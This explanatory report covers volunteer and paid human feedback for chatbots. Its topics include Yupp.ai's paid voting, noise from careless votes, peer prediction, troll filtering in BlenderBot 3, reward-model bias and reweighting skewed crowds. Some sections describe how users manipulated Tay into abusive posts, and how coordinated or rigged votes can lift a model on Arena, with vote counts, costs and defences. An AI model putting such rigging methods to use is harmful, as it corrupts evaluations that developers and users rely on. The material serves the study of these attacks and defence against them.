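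If a vote earns a card worth 68 credits, the user gains 18 credits, or 1.8 cents, after spending 50 on the prompt. A user starting from zero would need 278 such votes to reach a balance of 5,000 credits. Someone who votes once a minute earns $1.08 an hour, near the bottom of Tom's Guide's estimate of $1 to $5. The easiest way to earn more was to vote faster by not reading the answers, and someone who votes every ten seconds earns $6.48 an hour.

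The reviewer at Tom's Guide made $6 in about half an hour, which would take 333 votes at this rate, or one every five seconds. *Yupp.ai Review*, a user's post on the blogging site Steemit, mentions a joining bonus of 5,000 credits, which probably accounts for most of the $6.

As far as users could see, their payment didn't depend on choosing honestly. If the cat owner had asked Yupp how to introduce the dog, they would have received a card whether they chose the slow introduction, chose the side-by-side food bowls, or tossed a coin. The reviewer noticed that ticking more feedback options seemed to pay more, and that equally useful feedback could earn very different amounts. Users could also leave the feedback on its default options and still get a card, according to Make Tech Easier. The cards didn't reward lying either, so a user who had read both answers might as well vote honestly, but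 they earned nothing extra for reading them.

Yupp may have checked quality privately. According to the Steemit post, withdrawals were often "temporarily unavailable", and Yupp expected users to be "responsible" over time without saying what this meant. A secret standard is harder to cheat, but users can't learn from it how to vote more carefully. Recruiting friends also paid far better than voting. PaidFromSurveys' *Yupp.ai Review* lists 5,000 credits for a referral, as much as those 278 votes.

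The credits certainly attracted people who wanted to earn money. *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025) came out in the month of the launch and was addressed to "degens", cryptocurrency enthusiasts who chase speculative rewards. The guide is weak evidence of abuse, because it told them to avoid mindless repetition and give rich, consistent feedback. But it presented good feedback as a way to stand out as a top contributor, and people with that aim will give whatever feedback they think the company values.

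Yupp's founders announced its closure on 31 March 2026, less than a year after launch (Powered by AI, *Yupp.ai shuts down after raising $33M from a16z crypto's Chris Dixon*, 2026). According to Failory, they said that people were moving from chatbots to agents and that AI labs had turned to expert raters. Neither reason shows that Yupp's votes were bad, though the second suggests that labs no longer saw millions of cheap votes as a substitute for people who knew the subject.

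### What careless votes do to a ranking

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careless voting could distort Arena. They took about 55,000 real votes on 64 models, replaced some of them with random ones and recalculated the ranking. They followed three models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
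|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places. The direction of the moves looks like chance, since Llama 2 13B fell with 5% random votes and rose with 10%. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the data, so each had few votes.

Random votes don't favour any model, but they move every contest closer to an even split. A model that wins 60% of honest votes wins 59% once a tenth of all votes are random, and its lead shrinks from 70 Arena points to 63. With enough votes, most models should still rank in the same order.

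Hurried voters are more likely to click on whichever answer looks better at a glance than to choose at random, and that favours some models. Suppose honest voters are evenly split between two models, and a tenth of all voters simply choose the longer answer. The wordier model then wins 55% of the votes and leads by 35 rating points. In November 2026, only 45 points separated first place on Arena from 30th. Style control would remove some of this advantage.

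Zhao and colleagues also replaced votes with hostile ones that always supported a chosen model. When 10% of votes were hostile, each of the three models rose at least four places, so deliberate rigging moves a model more reliably than carelessness does.

Nobody knows how many of Arena's voters are careless, and it is hard to find out because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to judge answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement, fifteen of their twenty agreement scores were below 10, including five below zero. On questions like these, a site that threw out unusual votes would also throw out honest ones.

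Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, ran into a similar limit when it tried to predict its raters' choices. It predicted about 66% of them correctly from the length, structure and judged quality of each conversation. When two answers were close, the choice depended on things Prolific had not measured.

The person who asked a question may know things that an outside checker doesn't. Cai and Li (2025) describe users as the best judges of answers to their own questions, but note the lack of quality control over their votes. For example, a cat owner who knows that their cat hides from visitors for days might vote for the answer that best suits that cat. A stranger who reads the same two answers might think the owner voted carelessly.

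Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how each user ranks the models overall, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This can only work for people who vote often. They also suggest asking voters for written reasons, which might make them think harder. Yupp did ask for reasons, but if users earned more by ticking more boxes, careless users had an incentive to tick them all.

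Another remedy is to mix in "golden questions", whose right answers are known with high certainty. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) worked out how to choose these questions to give annotators a reason to stay careful. The questions have to look like ordinary ones, which is easy when a company hands out the tasks. Arena's visitors bring their own questions and would notice a strange one. A site could instead occasionally pair a normal answer with a deliberately broken one, but this would give bad answers to people who had come for help.

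### Rewarding honesty without knowing the right answer

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan treat careless and dishonest feedback as an incentive problem, that of setting rewards so that people do best when they make an effort and tell the truth. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, covers peer prediction, which attempts to set such rewards when nobody can check the answers. Peer prediction rewards each answer according to its statistical relation to other people's answers.

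Suppose two volunteers check chatbot answers for false statements. One answer in five contains a false statement, and a careful checker reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. Two careful checkers will agree on 82% of the answers. A lazy volunteer who marks everything as fine will agree with a careful one 74% of the time. If the site awarded points for agreement alone, careful checking would earn a volunteer only about a tenth more points.

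A simple form of peer prediction subtracts the agreement that would happen anyway, without any record of which answers were false. A volunteer gains a point for matching their partner's verdict on the same answer and loses a point if their verdict on one answer matches their partner's on a different one. Two careful checkers match 82% of the time on the same answer and about 62% of the time on different answers, because "fine" is the usual verdict. Each therefore earns about 0.20 points per answer on average. The lazy volunteer matches 74% of the time in both cases and so earns nothing on average, as does someone who tosses a coin.

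The method suits repeated judgements about shared facts or measurements. *Platform Incentives* describes a related one, the Personalised Peer Truth Serum, for people who share fitness data. A one-off vote on Arena lacks most of what the method needs, because at least two people have to judge the same pair of answers and each has to judge several pairs. When the cat owner asks about the dog, the two models write new answers, only the owner sees them, and the owner may never come back.

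A site could show the same pairs to many regular voters, but differences in taste would still reduce the reward for honest votes. OpenAI's paid labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If the site shuffles which answer comes first, votes on different pairs match half the time, so an honest vote would earn about 0.73 − 0.50, or 0.23 points. If everyone picked the longer answer instead, their votes would always match on the same pair and still match half the time on different ones. Each vote would then earn 0.50 points, more than twice as many as an honest vote, even though the voters ignored what the answers say.

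People with unusual needs would do worst. In the invented screen-reader example, 82% of users slightly prefer answers with emoji and tables, and the other 18%, who use screen readers, can't use those answers. A screen-reader user who voted honestly would match a randomly chosen partner only 18% of the time and lose 0.32 points per vote on average. They would gain 0.32 points per vote if they voted for the answer they couldn't use.

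### Whether rewards drive out interest

Rewards might also make people less willing to help for free. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of this effect. A common test is to reward some people for an activity, then leave everyone free to do what they like and see who carries on with it.

Rewards for taking part reduced this free-choice interest by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28. A drop of 0.40 would leave the average rewarded person less interested than about 66% of unrewarded people. What people said about their interest changed less, by 0.15 for taking part and 0.17 for finishing. Positive feedback instead made people more likely to continue.

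Yupp's cards resemble the rewards that did the most harm, since users got them for taking part and finishing. But psychologists disagree about how general the harm is. Cameron, Banko and Pierce answered Deci and colleagues' meta-analysis with their own, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*. An earlier review by Cameron and Pierce had concluded that the negative effects were limited and easy to prevent.

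Whoever is right, a reward can only drive out interest that already exists. Someone who joined Yupp for the money therefore had less interest to lose than Aya's contributors, who wanted chatbots to handle Telugu poetry properly. The experiments also mostly measure whether people carry on, so they don't show whether the feedback is good, since even a very keen volunteer can judge poorly.

In *Gamification in Volunteer Feedback*, Siebeneicher, Söderqvist and Palamas report a small experiment that also examined the quality of the feedback. They sent a survey to volunteers at four Swedish charities and randomly gave some of them a version with badges and confetti. Fifty-seven people started the survey, and 76% of the badge group finished it, compared with 68% of the others. The badge group took a median of 7 minutes and wrote 45 words, while the others took 9.5 minutes and wrote 72. Some badges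 were for writing more, but only three people clicked to see what any of the badges were for.

These differences were not statistically significant, and with 57 people the study could have missed a real effect in either direction. It provides no evidence that badges made people who were already willing to take part more thoughtful.

Old Weather's volunteers had a more competitive reward. They copied weather records from old ships' logbooks for climate scientists, and could rise from cadet to lieutenant to captain. Each ship's captain was the volunteer who had classified the most of its pages, according to the citizen-science platform Zooniverse (2013). By 2013, the volunteers had read more than a million pages in three years. In Scientific American's *Volunteers Plug Holes in the Climate Record*, the project's lead scientist, Philip Brohan, estimates that a professional would have needed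 28 years to do what they finished in the first six months.

The ranks were only part of what motivated volunteers, because many also became absorbed in the history they were reading. Competition gave people close behind the captain a reason to hurry, but it discouraged some volunteers. *"I want to be a captain! I want to be a captain!"* (2013), a study of the project, links competition to stress and to a loss of motivation when one person had built up a lead that nobody could catch.

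A volunteer on another Zooniverse project, bjy21, opened the forum discussion *Promotion/Level-Up System* to ask for similar promotions. An administrator replied that such rewards can backfire, because status based on the number of classifications could encourage "quick and sloppy" work. The administrator added that the chance to see interesting things and take part in real science often motivated people most. Sloppy work is also easier to repair in a project like Old Weather than in an arena, because a second reader can correct a miscopied temperature, but nobody can look up which of two answers the cat owner really preferred.

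### Players compared with paid workers

A game can also do without most of these rewards if people enjoy playing it. For *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) built a game at Facebook called LIGHT to collect conversations for training chatbots. A player and an AI model played characters, such as a thief, in a fantasy world and exchanged six lines each. The player could then move to a new place, meet someone new, change characters or stop.

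LIGHT had stars, badges and a leaderboard. A second model gave each of the player's lines up to five stars for how well it fitted the character and the conversation so far. In practice, the stars depended on the probability the model assigned to the line, so a predictable line could earn more stars than a witty one.

The researchers already had similar conversations written by paid workers, which allowed a direct comparison:

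| | Paid workers | Unpaid players |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,052 | 13,188 |
| Lines written by people | 110,877 | 230,992 |
| Average length of a line, in words | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| Cost per line, relative to paid workers | 1 | about 1/5 |
| Accuracy of a model trained on equal amounts of data | 80.6% | 83.6% |

The model was tested on how often it could pick the line a person had really written from 20 candidates. Reaching 80.6% accuracy cost more than eight times as much with paid workers' data as with players' data. The only cost counted for the players was the advertising that brought them to the game.

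That comparison favours the players, because the test conversations came from the game too. On conversations written by paid workers, adding the players' data helped much less, raising accuracy from 87.1% to 87.7% in familiar settings and from 82.4% to 83.5% in new ones. On the game's conversations, training on all the data from both sources gave the best result, 87.2%, compared with about 86% for all the players' data alone. The study still makes a good case for games as a cheap source of conversation, especially for a chatbot that will talk to people like the players.

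Even careless play was useful as training data. When Shuster and colleagues removed the conversations with the fewest stars, accuracy fell slightly, from 87.1% to 86.7%. A bored player still writes an example of how a person talks, but a random vote contains no information about which answer is better.

The players' tastes shaped the data, though. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as paid workers, "quest" 5.4 times as often and "hug" 3.7 times as often, but wrote about peasants and fields only half as often. They wanted adventure, while paid workers would discuss last year's harvest or taxes. A model trained only on the game would learn little about the duller conversations common in ordinary life.

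Enjoyment was also a misleading measure of the models themselves, because it favored one that made more mistakes. In Shuster and colleagues' comparison, people chose to play another round about three percentage points less often with a larger model than with a smaller one. Workers paid to help explain the difference marked 5.3% of the larger model's lines as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% of the smaller one's. But the larger model contradicted itself less, strayed from the subject less, and confused its character or location in 5.3% of its lines, compared with 9.1% for the smaller model.

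## Coordinated voting, trolls and the defences against them

Careless volunteers mostly add noise to feedback, but hostile ones bias it in a direction they choose. For example, in March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

### Learning from a crowd that includes trolls

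Meta tried again in 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot designed to keep improving from its users' conversations and feedback. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that paid crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

To measure how much harm trolls could do, the researchers trained a model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. It learned from only 200 messages, labelled by simulated users who each supplied about ten labels. Half of the users were honest and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

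The most successful method for finding the trolls uses each user's whole record. It divides the messages into groups, trains a model on all but one group, and uses that model to predict the labels in the remaining group. It repeats this until every message has a predicted label. Users whose labels differ from the predictions too often lose all their labels, and everyone else loses only the labels that differ. If the limit were 50%, a user who differed on seven of ten messages would lose all ten labels, and a user who differed on two would lose two.

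The table shows how often the final model was wrong on a clean test set. With honest users only, it was wrong 4% of the time.

| Labels removed before training | Trolls who usually reverse the label | Trolls who often label at random | Trolls who send only subtle unsafe messages and mark them safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| All labels from suspicious users | 23% | 13% | 38% |
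| Both | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Every wrong label, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Removing whole users was too harsh when used alone, because even trolls gave some correct labels. The combined method worked well against trolls who reversed labels, and when there were no trolls it raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%. It made results worse in the last column, probably because the data held no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse. The model had learned about such messages only from trolls, so its predictions matched their labels. This is a serious gap, since people who wanted a chatbot to accept a particular kind of abuse might well behave this way.

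Ju and colleagues also tested the approach on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. Considering a user's other messages again helped to spot the bad ones. But these users had not labelled anything, so the test shows that the approach can find rude messages, but not whether it can find false ratings. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta planned to filter the chatbot's future training data by user.

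Consistent trolls can be less of a problem than erratic ones. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) used a statistical model of how individual raters behave, similar to those used in marking essays. The model inferred accurate labels even when most users were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent with one another, because the right answer can be worked out from users who always give the wrong one once that pattern is clear. It did less well when trolls answered at random, since random answers carry no information about the right one.

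Like peer prediction, all these methods need several judgements from the same person.

### How many votes it takes to move a ranking

A group could try to promote a model on Arena by agreeing to vote for it, a tactic called brigading. Three studies have simulated this by adding votes to copies of Arena's past data, without affecting the live ranking.

Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, used 1.7 million real votes. They assumed an attacker who could recognise the favoured model 95% of the time and faced no defences. Lifting a model to first place took 696 votes from second and 3,127 from fifth. The researchers write that moving one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in their results, raising the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236 and pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125.

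The attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast those 696 votes, and 206,000 to cast the 3,127, because the favoured model rarely came up. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes, and the lowest-ranked one climbed four places with 381 votes.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack. In one example, Microsoft's Phi-3-small model rose one place after about 27,000 ordinary new votes, but 15 places with rigged votes. Their "votes" correspond to the earlier study's prompts, so their attack gained 15 places with less effort than the earlier one needed to gain one place at the top. However, Phi-3-small was not one of the leading models, which are usually harder to move.

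Min and colleagues' first tests gave the attacker advantages a real attacker would lack, such as knowing every model's name and facing no competing voters. A more realistic test used 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, and the attacker had to guess the names. The average gain was five places when the attacker had the full voting history and three when the attacker had only the published scores.

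*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest simulations, which used about 100,000 votes, roughly as many as Arena's separate rankings for code and search contain. Adding up to 10,000 votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and 2,000 were often enough to raise a model two or three. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number already in the ranking, so a shift that takes 2,000 votes among 100,000 would take about 100,000 in Arena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million.

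A group can move a ranking even if its members vote honestly, by mainly asking questions that suit one model. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, this raised some models by up to 15 places. Such coordination is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. If thousands of Hungarian speakers started using Arena in the same week, they would legitimately favour whichever model wrote the best Hungarian.

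### What the defences cost

No site can stop someone who hires enough people to vote, so Yangsibo Huang and colleagues aim to make rigging expensive. They worked with Arena's developers, and their study describes the defences the site had or planned in January 2025.

| Defence | Effect on someone rigging votes | Cost to honest users | Use by Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Needs an email address, phone number or social media profile for each account | Less anonymity, which may change who takes part and what they ask | Planned in January 2025 |
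| Bot checks | Makes automated voting harder or dearer | Extra steps, and sometimes puzzles | Some in place by January 2025, more planned |
| Rate limits | Needs more accounts | Keen users may have to stop | In place by January 2025 |
| Anomaly detection | Risks losing votes that look unusual | People with unusual tastes may lose theirs too | In place by January 2025 |
| Delayed publication | Can't lift a new model with a handful of early votes | A longer wait for scores | At least 1,000 votes before a score appears |
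| Down-weighting | Gets less effect from some votes | Some honest votes count for less too | Proposed by researchers |

The defences work best together. Without them, one account could submit all 45,000 prompts needed to move from second place to first, and the main expense would be about $440 for preparation. If each account could submit only 100 prompts, the attacker would need 450 accounts, and a login requirement would make each account harder to get. Refusing to count repeated questions would add about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 in total. That rule would do less to stop a company promoting its own model, because a company can recognise its own model's answers more easily.

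Strict limits also affect honest people. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues suggest a limit such as the median number of prompts per user, which about half of all users would reach. Arena tells visitors to vote as often as they like, so its limits are presumably much looser. Its April 2026 rules set the 1,000-vote minimum but don't mention login, bot checks or rate limits.

Anomaly detection compares someone's votes with the choices most people would make. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues flag a user if an honest voter would have such an unusual record less than 1% of the time, so the test also flags about 1% of honest voters. On a site with 100,000 honest voters and 200 people rigging votes, it would flag about 1,000 honest people even if it caught all 200 vote riggers.

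Attackers can also hide by voting normally much of the time. A site could catch some of them by adding random errors to its published scores, because anyone who copied "normal" votes from the ranking would copy the errors too. But everyone else would get a less accurate ranking.

Min and colleagues tested a filter that ignored any vote for the weaker model when the stronger one had more than a 70% chance of winning. Their attack still moved a model up six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter would also badly distort the results of honest voting. A model that really wins 75% of its contests with a weaker one would seem to win all of them, because every vote for the weaker model would be ignored.

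Down-weighting has a precedent in elections. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry ranking behaves much like the Borda count, in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets one point more than the next one down. Supporters can help their favourite by nominating extra candidates who rank below the favourite but above its rivals. Kiribati uses this system for some elections, and researchers have documented tactical voting and tactical nominations there. Nauru gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, so low places matter much less and the same tactics seem to be far less effective.

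Fleisig and colleagues adapted Nauru's idea by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With this change, the most that anyone could gain by entering extra models fell from 15 places to 8. But the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the change prevents the largest jumps but not smaller ones.

None of the three studies reports a real case of rigging on Arena. In a note published with Yangsibo Huang and colleagues' paper, Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. This is only modest reassurance, because Arena has an interest in its ranking's reputation and votes spread across many accounts are hard to detect.

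### Bets on the ranking

Bettors, as well as AI companies, could profit from moving a model up Arena's text ranking. On the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, people bet on who will lead that ranking at the end of each month. A contract pays a dollar if it wins, and its price reflects how likely traders think that result is.

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), from a site that promotes both Polymarket and Kalshi, lists monthly trading volumes. Polymarket's total about $202 million from August 2025 to October 2026. They peaked at $36 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026, when Kalshi's volume was about $97,000. Volume overstates how much people stood to win, because a contract counts again each time someone resells it.

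The two exchanges have different rules for December 2026:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What people bet on | A named model | A company |
| When the exchange checks Arena | 31 December, 10 a.m. Eastern time | 31 December, noon Eastern time |
| What decides the winner | Rank based on margins of error | The ranking's "Rank" column |
| What breaks a tie | Score, then number of votes, then earlier release | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order of companies |

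Both use the ranking without style control, so long answers keep their advantage. Both also break ties by score. Several models often share first place, so a bet can depend on a difference of a few points that may be pure chance.

Anyone rigging a bet would need to change the ranking only briefly, since each exchange checks it once. New leaders are the easiest targets because they often have only a few thousand votes. On 24 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon, also a Google model, by 11 points. If the two had swapped places, the winner would have changed on Kalshi but not on Polymarket, where Google would have won either way.

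Polymarket's prices put Google's chance of winning in November at 97.25% and Anthropic's at 1.45%. At that price, a $1,000 bet on Anthropic would have paid about $69,000 if it had won. That was a strong incentive to cheat, but the low price also suggests traders thought anyone who tried was unlikely to succeed.

DeFi Rate reports no case of bettors rigging Arena's votes. A person with inside information wouldn't need to rig them, because companies see the results of their private tests before the public does. An employee could bet on a strong new model before its score appears.

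### Raters who exaggerate

Besides trolls, people who sincerely want a shared model to behave in a certain way may distort their feedback, exaggerating their views to pull the model further in that direction. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how to prevent this. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

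One of their examples has two raters and two styles a model could adopt. The first rater cares only about practical advice and the second only about kindness. Style A scores 0.5 for practicality and 0.5 for kindness, while style B scores 0.75 for practicality and 0 for kindness. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer chooses A.

If the first rater pretends to dislike kindness as much as they like practicality, style A appears worthless to them. Its total falls to 0.5, and the developer chooses B. The first rater's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, one such rater can make the result almost useless to everyone else, however many raters there are.

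Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that raters cannot manipulate, gives people in the worst case only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that when an election has three or more possible winners, the only voting rules nobody can manipulate are those that always follow one particular voter and those under which at most two of the options can ever win.

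Suppose ten raters each have a favourite answer that is worth 1 to that rater and 0 to the others, and another answer is worth 0.99 to all ten. A rule that always follows the same rater can't be manipulated, but here it gives a total satisfaction of 1, while the compromise gives 9.9.

The researchers therefore propose a method that leaves raters only a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each quality of an answer, then takes the median of those weights, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. If five raters give kindness weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the median and the average are 3. If the last rater claims a weight of 500, the average jumps to 102 but the median stays at 3.

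This works only if the developer can adjust every quality separately, for example by making answers kinder without making them longer, and each rater makes many varied comparisons. One part of the possible error grows in proportion to the number of raters and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each one makes. If the number of raters doubles, each must therefore make four times as many comparisons to keep that part the same. A paid panel might make enough comparisons, but volunteers like those at the Basque arena event make far too few.

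Using the median can also discount the views of people who have good reason to feel strongly. In the earlier example, 82 of 100 users rate decorated answers 0.1 higher than plain ones, and 18 screen-reader users rate them 0.9 lower. The average difference is −0.08, which favours plain answers, but the median is +0.1, which favours decorated ones. The researchers' proof that the median gives nearly the best result assumes that the median will be close to the average when there are many raters, which isn't true when opinions are this lopsided. The 18 users can't use the decorated answers, but the method would treat their strong objection the same as an exaggeration.

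## Who takes part, and whether reweighting can correct it

The screen-reader users in that example could at least vote, but on a real volunteer site they may be missing altogether, because people choose whether to take part. Self-selection skews feedback in three ways. Some kinds of people are more likely to join, a few of those who join give much of the feedback, and volunteers ask chatbots about different things than other users do.

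### Who joins

OpenAssistant is one of the few projects to have surveyed its contributors. Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. They varied more in education and knowledge of AI, for example, and about 40% had never contributed to an open-source project.

These figures come from the chat-server survey of 270 people, or 2% of the volunteers. A random sample of that size would estimate the share of men to within about four percentage points, but this one favoured the keenest contributors, so the true share could be well above or below 89%. Men still very likely far outnumbered women. Even if men were three times as likely as women to answer, about 73% of the volunteers would have been men.

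Arena has published much less about its voters. LMArena describes them as a diverse global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no numbers. Arena's privacy policy lists age and country of residence among the details it may collect. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which introduces a release of 140,000 conversations, mentions no such details in its description of the data. It reports that the conversations were in more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English.

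*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a draft by a University of Toronto economist, describes Arena's users as a specialised group that includes researchers, engineers and early adopters. That is plausible, but the draft cites no survey of these users. Outsiders can't tell what share of Arena's voters are women, or over 60.

### A few people do much of the work

OpenAssistant's volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each, but a small number of "power users" supplied a significant part of the data. Someone who completed 4,600 tasks had as much influence as 100 average volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably over-represent the values and interests of these users.

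Arena's users cast fewer votes each. The 2024 data that Caoui studied contain 106,134 battles from 49,382 users, or about two per user, but one session in the 2025 data contains 118 votes. When LMArena analysed what people ask about, it counted each session once so that long sessions would not dominate, but its ranking counts every vote.

Repeated votes also make a ranking look more certain than it is, because one person's votes tend to be similar. Suppose 100 people cast ten votes each, and the correlation between any two votes by the same person is 0.1. Under a standard survey formula, we divide the number of votes by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, so the 1,000 votes carry as much information as about 526 votes from different people.

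A site can make this correction only if it knows which votes came from the same person. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. They acknowledge that they couldn't adjust their margins of error for repeat visitors because the site has no user accounts.

A site with accounts could also give every person the same total weight. That would stop a few enthusiasts from dominating, but in a project like OpenAssistant it would reduce the influence of the heaviest contributors, who had the most practice at applying the guidelines.

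### What volunteers ask about

Arena attracts a larger share of technical questions than ChatGPT does. Caoui sorted Arena's English-language battles into the categories that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT conversations. Maths and coding made up 25% of the battles in summer 2024 and 17% in spring and summer 2025. On ChatGPT, their share fell from 12% in 2024 to 5.1% in 2025.

This difference can change which model wins. Suppose a model wins 60% of the votes on maths and coding and 48% on everything else. It would win 50.1% of all votes with Arena's 2025 mix of questions, but 48.6% with ChatGPT's mix.

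Caoui corrected for the difference by reweighting Arena's prompts to match ChatGPT's. This is the easiest of the three skews to correct, because the prompts are on record and software can sort them, but how to classify them is still a matter of judgement. LMArena classified 26% of prompts as coding in mid-2025, twice Caoui's figure, probably because it counts any conversation that involves code.

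Reweighting the questions also doesn't change who votes. If programmers cast most of the votes on recipes, giving recipes more weight gives more weight to programmers' taste in recipes. Caoui suggests that Arena's users may notice small differences in quality or formatting that most people would miss.

### Whether different people prefer different models

A skewed crowd would do little harm if everyone liked the same models. Two large studies with paid participants suggest that they don't.

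For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 AI models in late 2023. They asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

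People's backgrounds partly predicted what they talked about. For example, older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones. After controlling for conversation type, the researchers found that 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

Rankings also varied between regions. A small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. These are the most extreme cases, so luck probably exaggerates them. The researchers found that even random samples of 100 participants could produce quite different rankings.

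OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena's data. PRISM's participants were more diverse, which may explain the difference, but they also talked about more controversial subjects and were paid to take part. The researchers also told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, which removed most of the advantage of writing at length.

In PRISM's most useful experiment, the researchers tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They drew groups of 100 people from their US sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited other participants. Groups of men tended to choose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by representative groups. Groups of white people chose models that suited the whole sample better on average but suited non-white participants worse.

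No group could have chosen a model that pleased everybody. The most popular model in the US sample would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time if shown beside three other models picked at random.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a larger comparison by Prolific. The company recruited 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, divided into 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants chose their own subject, talked to two unnamed models for at least three turns and then said which was better. The study covered 28 models.

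Age made the largest difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, ranked first among the older group in both countries.

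Some of this movement is noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise should move the rankings at least as much across ethnic and political groups, because HUMAINE divided people into more of those groups than age groups. Models' ranks moved only about half as far across those groups, so the effect of age is probably real. A volunteer crowd with a median age of 26, like OpenAssistant's, would probably have rated Magistral Medium higher than the general public would.

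Prolific has a commercial interest in finding self-selected crowds inadequate, because it sells access to the alternative. But it has released its data, so others can check the result. HUMAINE did not compare men with women, so it can't show how much OpenAssistant's most obvious skew matters.

### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Skewed feedback could also affect the reward models used in training. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, three of them from OpenAssistant, on 493 questions from US opinion surveys.

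For each question, Elle had the reward model score every possible answer and converted the scores into percentages. On a yes-or-no question, scores of 2 for yes and 1 for no become 73% and 27%. If 60% of a group had answered yes, the gap would be 13 percentage points and the model's match with that group would be 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

The overall match with people depended mainly on the model, but the order of the groups from best matched to worst was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The order was most similar for income groups (0.91) and supporters of political parties (0.83). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Prompts meant to steer a reward model towards a particular group's views did not remove the pattern.

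This is surprising if reward models simply copy the people who trained them, because OpenAssistant grew out of an international community of machine-learning enthusiasts. The method may explain part of the pattern, since a reward model that scores every answer about the same will produce nearly even percentages and seem to match whichever group is most divided. The study is good evidence that several reward models share a bias towards some groups' opinions, but it doesn't trace that bias to the people who gave the feedback.

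### How reweighting works

Pollsters often correct a skewed sample with post-stratification, which reweights answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Each answer's weight is its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample.

Suppose a site collects one vote from each of 1,000 people. The share of men is the same as in OpenAssistant's survey, and everyone else is a woman. Men prefer answer A 60% of the time and women 40% of the time, and the population is half men and half women.

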